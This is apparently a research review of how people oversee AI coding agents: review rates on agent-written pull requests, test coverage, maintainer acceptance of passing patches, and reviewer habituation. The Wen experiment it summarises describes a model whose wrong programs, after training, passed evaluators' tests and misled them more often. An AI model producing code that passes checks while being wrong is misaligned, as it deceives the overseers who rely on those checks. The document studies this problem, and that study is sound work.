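| Recorded reviews from | Agent-written requests | Human-written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,781 (28.9%) | 1,924 (34.5%) |
| AI agents only | 3,939 (41.0%) | 1,932 (34.7%) |
| People and AI agents | 2,344 (24.4%) | 798 (14.3%) |
| People only | 552 (5.7%) | 920 (16.5%) |
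| Total | 9,616 | 5,574 |

People were about equally likely to leave a recorded review on agent-written requests (30.1%) and human-written ones (30.8%). The figure for the larger collection is lower, at 15.9%, because it includes many other projects, where people reviewed only about 10% of agent-written requests. Comparing 15.9% with 30.8% would wrongly suggest that reviewers neglect requests because an agent wrote them.

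The content of people's comments depended on whether an AI agent or a person had written the pull request. On agent-written requests, 25.9% of human comments told an AI agent what to do, for example to fix the formatting, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Most of the other comments fell into a category that includes both detailed criticism and remarks such as "thanks", so the number of human comments is a poor measure of how carefully people checked the code. In a separate comparison, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agent-written requests tended to receive more comments and merge faster than human-written ones, but the differences were negligible.

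Counts of merged and rejected requests don't measure how well reviewers detect faults. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, manually inspected the history of 717 agent-written requests. Of the 364 merged requests, 288 showed no revisions prompted by feedback and no changes by a reviewer, including 165 of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex but only 11 of the 49 from GitHub Copilot's agent. When reviewers did step in, they commonly dealt with missing tests, the setup of the automated runs or the project's conventions, and less often with the main function of the code.

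Of the 353 rejected requests, 126 had a visible technical failure, such as a failing test or a comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating another request or becoming inactive. The other 117 had no visible reason for rejection. So a rejection often doesn't mean a reviewer found a fault, and a merge without revisions may simply mean the code was right. To calculate a false acceptance rate from these records, researchers would need to know which merged requests were wrong.

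The records don't directly contradict the survey. Respondents who said they would block an AI-authored request meant one they couldn't fully verify, whereas the records cover every request, including trivial ones. Nearly all of the 33,596 requests also date from January to July 2025, and reviewers may have become stricter since then. But respondents could also be overestimating how strict they are.

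### More work for reviewers

Agents reduce the work of writing pull requests, but not necessarily the work of reviewing them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies of the extra work. One analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Another combined the histories of 294 projects with a survey and interviews. It found that pressure from AI-generated contributions was growing, and that merge rates for one-time contributors were 18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

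It's unclear whether the extra rounds make reviews more effective. They could mean that reviewers check AI-generated code more thoroughly, or that the code needs more correction. In the survey about AI-authored pull requests, 158 people explained why these are harder to approve, and 42 of them mentioned the size or number of the changes.

Reviewers with a long queue could also rely more on passing tests, because a pass is a quick reason to approve a change. That would fit Parasuraman's findings on complacency, but the studies of review work didn't measure whether it happens.

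Complex code could add to the problem. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites research on projects that adopted Cursor, an editor with a built-in coding agent. Development sped up considerably for a time, but the code became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic code checkers, and those increases lasted. In Singh's experiment, people accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex, so a project like this may need more careful review just as its reviewers receive more pull requests.

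Researchers found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars, and 74% of these policies required human involvement. Respondents to the survey on review effort wanted small changes, a contributor who answers questions, and evidence beyond a successful automated run. Such evidence would leave reviewers less to reconstruct, though they would still have to judge whether it was sound.

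### Requests with and without tests

If tests made reviewers less careful, projects might merge pull requests with tests more often or more quickly. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) compared agent-written pull requests that added or modified a test file with those that didn't. Each cell gives the figure for requests without test changes first.

| Agent | Median lines changed: without / with | Median hours until closed: without / with | Share merged: without / with |
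|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 183 / 1,736 | 1.03 / 4.15 | 70.6% / 72.1% |
| Codex | 39 / 133 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 86.2% / 85.2% |
| Copilot | 49 / 323 | 5.51 / 24.09 | 53.8% / 56.8% |
| Cursor | 139 / 852 | 0.56 / 7.04 | 75.6% / 71.6% |
| Devin | 78 / 335 | 3.43 / 38.72 | 60.6% / 44.1% |

For every agent except Codex, pull requests with test changes stayed open at least four times as long as those without. Merge rates were similar, except that Devin's requests with test changes were merged much less often. Haque and colleagues did not count review comments, so their results don't show whether tests led to more or less discussion.

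*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) shows a larger gap in merge rates among 4,387 pull requests that changed Java or Python code. Projects merged 62% of the requests with test changes (1,346 of 2,176) and 77% of those without (1,692 of 2,211). At face value, these figures suggest that tests make reviewers stricter or slower.

But the requests differed in other ways. Those with test changes had about three to nine times as many changed lines, partly because the count includes the tests. Agents also changed tests in 30% to 58% of requests for new features, but in only 1% to 13% of requests for documentation, which a reviewer can often approve quickly. A developer who asks an agent for tests may also choose harder tasks or describe them more clearly.

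Long reviews could also have led to tests, instead of the other way round. Depending on the agent, 2% to 24% of the pull requests with test changes had none until after submission. A reviewer may have asked for those tests and then waited for them.

Differences between projects can make merge rates differ between requests with and without tests, even if tests have no effect on reviewers. Suppose two projects each receive 100 requests. The first merges 90% of its requests whether or not they include tests, and 20 of its requests include them. The second merges 50% either way, and 80 of its requests include tests. Together they merge 18 + 40 = 58 of the 100 requests with tests, and 72 + 10 = 82 of the 100 without. The merge rate is 24 percentage points lower for requests with tests only because the stricter project receives most of them.

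Milanese and colleagues compared agent-supported pull requests, in which developers and agents both took part, with human-written ones, using 114,134 merged requests from 391 Java projects. Across all projects, 60.1% of agent-supported requests and 59.4% of human-written ones changed test code. But when they compared requests of the same size within the same project, the odds of a test change were 1.65 times as high for agent-supported requests. In a project where 60% of human-written requests change tests, this would mean about 71% of agent-supported ones do. The difference did not show up in the overall comparison because projects vary in how much they use agents and how often they change tests.

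Agent-supported requests were also less likely than human-written ones to modify or delete existing tests. So the delivery example, in which the agent changes the expected result of an old test, is not typical of how agents handle tests. But these figures don't show how many of the modified tests were wrong.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code with 567 others by the same developers in the same projects. The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the others. In a sample of the merged requests, 18.8% of those written with Claude Code included work on tests, compared with 4.5% of the others. The developers may have given Claude Code different tasks, so we can't conclude that the tests, or even the agent, caused the lower merge rate.

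Even a pull request that changes a test file may barely test the new code. Milanese and colleagues' summary of further results from the study of Java and Python requests reports that the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents added in Java and 27.0% in Python. When agents changed both code and tests, their test changes raised that share in only 35.9% of Java requests and 22.5% of Python requests. A comparison of requests with and without tests therefore groups tests that exercise the new code with tests that barely run it.

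The figures for Codex are another reason not to treat the time a request stays open as a measure of care. Its median request with tests closed in 0.01 hours, or less than a minute, although it changed 133 lines. A reviewer who first saw the code in the request could hardly have checked it in that time. When Haque and colleagues looked only at requests linked to a reported problem or a requested feature, the median for Codex rose to almost 18 hours with tests and was less than one hour without them. Merge rates for these requests were 81.5% with tests and 93.4% without. Narrowing the selection reversed the difference in time and created a gap in merge rates.

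### Patches that pass but that maintainers would not merge

Studies of benchmark patches avoid some of these problems because researchers already know the test results for the code that reviewers judge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed some of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge without changes. The reasons included inadequate tests, formatting problems and poor code quality.

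METR's own researchers made those judgements. For the study described earlier, METR (2026) instead recruited maintainers of the projects. Of the 296 AI-written patches they reviewed, 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The tasks were much smaller than in the 2025 study, with the original human patches changing about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in 2025.

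The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written patches. METR's figures imply that they accepted a little under 40% of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests. METR divides the AI rate by the human rate to allow for variation in maintainers' judgements, which gives an adjusted figure of a little over half. But the human rate is based on only 47 patches. The true human rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted figure between about 47% and 70%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

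The maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their projects had once merged, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a patch was wrong. On average, they rated the human-written patches as about 90% of the way to being ready, which suggests that many of their objections were minor. The agents were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while developers can usually revise a patch after feedback. But METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

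The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't work or broke other code, and others for poor quality, such as wordy code or departures from the project's standards, which ordinary tests don't check. When METR moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, acceptance rose only slightly, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only quality problems. A maintainer who rejects one of these patches hasn't necessarily found a fault that the tests missed.

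Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong support this distinction. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three AI systems in which 7.8% of the patches that passed the SWE-bench tests were incorrect. Shen's figure was 18.6%, based on stronger tests and patches from a larger group of agents. METR's maintainers rejected about 60% of passing patches, far more than either figure. Wrong behaviour therefore probably explains only some of the rejections, although the studies used different patches and stronger tests can still miss faults.

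Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. The maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written patches that had failed, covering 27 reported problems, and METR found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. In these projects, a maintainer could reasonably set aside a patch that failed the tests, but still needed to review one that passed.

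## Where the studies agree and differ

The main studies gave participants different kinds of tests, and some gave them none, so the results don't all bear on the same question. In the table, a dash means the study supplied no tests or reported no such measure.

| Study | Who wrote the tests | Could the tests be wrong? | Did people see them pass? | People | Detection of wrong code | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
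| Ferdowsi and colleagues | – (live values instead) | – | – | 17 | On one task, 0 of 8 submitted wrong code with live values and 3 of 9 without; could be chance | No significant difference |
| Fraser and colleagues | EvoSuite, from the code itself | Yes | Mostly | 97 | No significant difference from testing by hand | – |
| Fakhoury and colleagues | A language model | Yes | They judged the tests before seeing code | 15 | 84% chose correctly after marking tests, 40% with code alone | 15.9 against 13.5 out of 20; not significant |
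| Kaufman and Murali | Language models | Yes, half were | No | 86 | Caught 49% of wrong assertions | About equal for right and wrong assertions |
| Wen and colleagues | The people checking | Yes | Yes | 10 | Accepted 48% of wrong programs after the model's training, 30% before | Mostly 75% sure when they accepted wrong programs |
| Perry and colleagues | – | – | – | 47 | Fewer secure answers with an assistant on four of five tasks; weak evidence | Higher with an assistant |
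| METR (2026) | The projects' developers | Seldom | METR told them | 4 | Rejected about 60% of passing patches, not all of them wrong | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | Varied | Yes | Varied | 239 | Self-reports only | 15.5% had high initial trust in AI-authored requests, 52.7% in human-authored ones |

Where researchers measured confidence, it was usually a poor guide to whether people were right. Stated trust can also fail to predict whether people follow an AI's advice. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, 34 engineers said they trusted an AI reviewer more when it explained its recommendations in more detail, but their trust didn't correlate with how often they followed the recommendations.

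No study in the table had people judge the same incorrect programs with and without passing tests. The evidence on whether tests help people find errors or lead them to check the code less carefully is therefore indirect.

### Evidence for better detection and for less scrutiny

The TiCoder study by Fakhoury and colleagues is the best evidence that tests help people detect wrong code, although the tests also shortened the list of programs people had to check. Two other results support this. People who saw live values noticed tied letter pairs that others overlooked, and more people corrected a wrong assertion when OASIs showed them an input on which it failed. In each case, people could compare a specific result with what they wanted.

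EvoSuite's users also had specific results to look at, but they didn't find significantly more faults than people who tested by hand. One likely reason is that they had more to read. EvoSuite could produce dozens of tests for a class, while TiCoder's users answered only two questions per task.

The evidence that tests reduce scrutiny comes mostly from real projects. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) suggests that reviewers may have more confidence in code that has passed its automated build and tests. According to earlier research summarised in *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023), developers handle pull requests that pass faster and are more likely to merge them, but these pull requests also tend to attract new participants to the review. Faster handling could mean that developers scrutinised the code less or that there was less to fix.

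*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) found that reviewers spent less of their discussion on improving tests and detecting defects after projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests automatically. Reviewers may have relied on the automated runs to find defects, or the runs may have caught defects that reviewers would otherwise have pointed out.

A passing test might also remove the cue that makes people look more closely. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study in which Gu and colleagues observed 22 professional analysts checking AI-generated data analyses. The analysts began by checking what the tool had done and, once something looked off, examined whether the results made sense. If programmers work the same way, a passing test could keep them from asking whether the results make sense, though Gu's study didn't examine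 this.

Several results count against the idea that reviewers generally become less careful. Wen and colleagues' evaluators worked slightly longer on the programs that misled them more often, METR's maintainers rejected most of the patches they knew had passed, and Spadini's reviewers found just as many defects in production code when they read the tests first. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) argues that engineers may leave decisions about test design to an AI and accept the results as evidence without enough scrutiny. It proposes a framework for collecting data on this, which would help because the argument is still largely theoretical.

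### Why tests helped in one study and misled people in another

Tests helped when people confirmed the behaviour they wanted and the tests then separated right programs from wrong ones. In the TiCoder study, people's correct answers about whether a test matched what they wanted ruled out wrong programs that they might otherwise have accepted.

Tests misled people when wrong code passed them. Wen's experiment shows this most clearly because the same ten evaluators used the same method throughout. After the model's training, some of its wrong programs passed all of the evaluators' tests, so the tests revealed less even though the evaluators hadn't become worse at testing.

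EvoSuite's tests started with the same weakness because the tool copied their expected results from the faulty code. A person could still expose a fault by correcting an expected result, but Kaufman and Murali's participants missed half of the wrong assertions they saw. The studies' findings are compatible because tests can help people eliminate wrong programs and still provide little information about the programs that remain.

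### Three causes of a higher miss rate

People may miss a larger share of errors when they have tests because they take less care, because the remaining errors are harder to find, or because the tests are wrong. These causes can be hard to tell apart. In the earlier example, people without tests accept 15 of 30 wrong programs, a miss rate of 50%. Suppose that 20 of the programs pass their tests, and that people who see the results reject the 10 that fail and accept 15 of the 20 that pass, a miss rate of 75%. Carelessness could explain the difference of 25 percentage points, but so could either of the other causes.

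But people without tests also accept 13 of those 20 programs, or 65%, so harder errors account for 15 of the 25 points. Suppose that five of the 20 programs pass only because a test checks for the wrong result. People accept three of these five without tests and all five with tests. They accept 10 of the other 15 in both cases. The wrong tests then account for the remaining 10 points. If people with tests had instead accepted more of the other 15, a likelier explanation would be that they checked the code less carefully.

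In Wen's experiment, the best explanation is that the errors were harder to find, because evaluators worked as hard as before. It is less clear how often an assistant's own tests miss such errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) argues that model-written tests reflect the error patterns of the models that wrote them. However, it found that these tests missed far more faults in human-written code than in model-written code, so it doesn't show that an assistant's tests are especially bad at catching the assistant's own mistakes.

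Wrong tests explain how checking could fail in the TiCoder study, where half the people who had to supply an output for one list gave the wrong one. They also explain part of the trouble with EvoSuite. The closest laboratory evidence that people take less care comes from Fang's experiment, where about half of the students with general AI assistants handed in tests without having seen whether they passed. The programs in that experiment were meant to be correct, so it provides little evidence about how people treat a wrong program after it passes a test.

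### The closest direct comparison

No published experiment appears to have randomly given people the same programs with or without bundled tests that pass. The closest is *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which people used a coding agent to write Python functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, ask the agent questions and run a set of visible checks.

The researchers varied whether the agent's code was correct, had a "silent" defect that the checks missed, or had a "blatant" defect that made the checks fail. Each participant worked under all three conditions, in an order balanced across participants. This design can show how people respond when a check exposes a defect, but not whether passing checks make them less careful, because every condition included checks.

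The silent defects also involved edge cases or less obvious requirements, so people might have missed more of them even without checks. Participants could move on to the next task only after the checks passed, which may have encouraged them to treat the task as finished at that point.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study, possibly the same one, of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants were confident even as they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks and didn't look for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. They may have done this because the visible checks passed, or they might have tested just as generically without them. Finding out would require a group that had no visible checks.

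### An experiment that would separate the causes

Suppose researchers prepare ten correct programs and ten incorrect ones, all of which pass their tests. They randomly assign each participant to one of three groups. The first group sees only the programs and their descriptions, the second also sees the passing tests, and the third sees all of this plus a warning about what the tests don't cover. Everyone judges all 20 programs and states how likely each is to be correct. The researchers record how long participants spend reading the code and which inputs they try.

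Every group judges the same programs, so a difference between groups can't be explained by one group having harder errors to find. If people shown passing tests read and test less and accept more wrong programs, that would be evidence that they were less careful. If they inspect the programs just as thoroughly but still accept more wrong ones, the passing tests may have made them want stronger evidence before rejecting a program. In either case, they would probably accept more right programs too, so the researchers need both right and wrong programs to distinguish a change in how readily people accept programs from a change in how well they tell right programs from wrong ones.

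Developers can have good reason to accept code more readily when it passes its tests, because in everyday work wrong programs fail tests more often than right ones do. The researchers could rule out this reason by telling all participants that half the programs are wrong, and telling those with tests that every program passes. A pass would then give no information about which programs are right, so participants who accepted more programs because of the tests would be making a mistake.

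To measure the effect of wrong tests separately, the researchers could give five of the wrong programs a passing test with a wrong expected result, and give the other five programs correct but incomplete tests. If the tests increased acceptance only for the programs with wrong expected results, a general loss of care would be unlikely to explain the increase.

The coverage warning would have to describe missing inputs, because the share of lines that tests run can be misleading. The lowercase-and-underscore function at the start has one line of code, and either of its two tests runs it, so a line-coverage report would show 100%. A more useful warning would be that neither test includes a string with more than one underscore. Correct programs would need similar warnings, or people could learn to reject any program that has one.

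Some evidence suggests that warnings can work. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites an experiment in which security prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of insecure code from manipulated ChatGPT answers. But the students in Park's study submitted insecure code even when they said they distrusted it, so general suspicion may not be enough. A warning that identifies a missing input also gives people something to test.

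The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the false acceptance rate is 50% without tests and 60% with them. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, the number of judgements of wrong programs needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.6 and p is their average, 0.55. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is about 387 judgements per group.

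If each person judges ten wrong programs, those judgements aren't independent, because some people accept more than others. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of judgements per person and r is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With ten judgements and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs about 735 judgements, or 74 people, and the three groups need 222 people in total. With a correlation of 0.3, each group would need 144 people.

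These figures assume only one comparison. If the researchers compare all three groups and divide the 5% significance threshold by three to limit false positives, each group needs about 99 people. Finding out whether wrong tests have a larger effect than incomplete ones would take many more people, because each comparison would use only half the wrong programs and the researchers would be comparing two differences.

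Using the same ten wrong programs throughout would also make the result depend on those ten. A better design would draw each person's programs from a larger collection and use every program equally often in each group.

### Rare errors and larger programs

Many of the laboratory tasks contained far more errors than programmers would expect from a good assistant in 2026. Four of the five programs in each TiCoder task were wrong, as were half of Kaufman and Murali's assertions and all of the generated code in Tang's experiment. By comparison, the two estimates given earlier were that 7.8% and 18.6% of patches that pass the SWE-bench tests are wrong.

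People searching for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

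In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 1% to 30% of trials had a target and searches in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people needed considerably stronger evidence before reporting one. This criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

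A shift like this can be reasonable. If a miss and a false rejection are equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes is

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d'

where p is now the share of programs that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm. Take a checker with a sensitivity of 2. When half the programs are wrong, the best criterion is 0 and the checker misses 16% of the wrong ones. When 10% are wrong, the best criterion is about 1.1 and the checker misses 54%.

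If an assistant made 80% fewer errors, the number of wrong programs out of 1,000 would fall from 500 to 100, but the number of wrong programs accepted would fall by only about a third, from 79 to 54. However, if accepting a wrong program were nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best criterion would still be 0 when 10% of programs are wrong, and a checker who became more lenient would be making a mistake.

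Whether a full check is worth the time depends on how often errors occur. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and missing an error wastes 600, so a full check saves time on average only when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. In an experiment with no human participants, an AI reviewer given these figures usually checked either everything or nothing, switching between the two near the 4.5% threshold.

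The idea that the low-prevalence effect applies to people checking code is a conjecture. A visual search usually takes seconds and has a known target, while a programmer may read for several minutes without knowing what kind of fault to look for. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and developers often don't find out for weeks. In some tasks that involve sorting borderline cases, people without feedback counted more items as targets when targets became rare, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

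People may also miss rare targets because their attention drifts. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most such misses to this. If the same happens with code, reminding reviewers that missing a fault has serious consequences may not help much.

The closest evidence from code review is *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects declined over the period.

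Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably approving more out of habit, noting that those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find less to criticise approve more and comment less. The agents were updated during the period, so their code may have improved, and the researchers didn't measure its quality or examine whether the requests had passed their tests.

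Other records of reviews are just as ambiguous. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a behavioural sign of habituation but not the expected decline in the language of reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI research projects, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests that used AI and to 46% on those that didn't, so the use of AI can't be the whole explanation. The rate would also fall if pull requests became longer and reviewers wrote the same number of comments on each one.

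Developers may miss a larger share of faults in agents' work than they did in the single-function experiments, because agents can change many files at once. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews of human-written code in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when a change affected more directories, and more likely when the review took longer. The difficulties people had in the single-function experiments, such as thinking of an input that exposes a fault, should apply to larger changes more reliably than the miss rates do.

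Researchers could test whether rare errors matter by varying the share of wrong programs in the proposed experiment, but making errors rare would require far more judgements. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of fake emails, used equal numbers of real and fake emails instead of realistic proportions for this reason. If each person judged 20 programs, each group would need 387 people (7,740 judgements) if one of the 20 were wrong, but only 74 people (1,480 judgements) if ten were.

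A software company could plant known faults in the changes its developers review, then remove the faults before release. Airports train and monitor screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The company could then count how many planted faults its reviewers miss, and compare that number when test results are visible and when they are not.

Planting faults might also help reviewers find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of trials. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback. For about half the students, every added trial contained a target, and for the others, half of the added trials did. In later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the added targets matched the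 real ones. If the same holds for code, planting off-by-one errors would help reviewers find other off-by-one errors, but probably not a missing security check.
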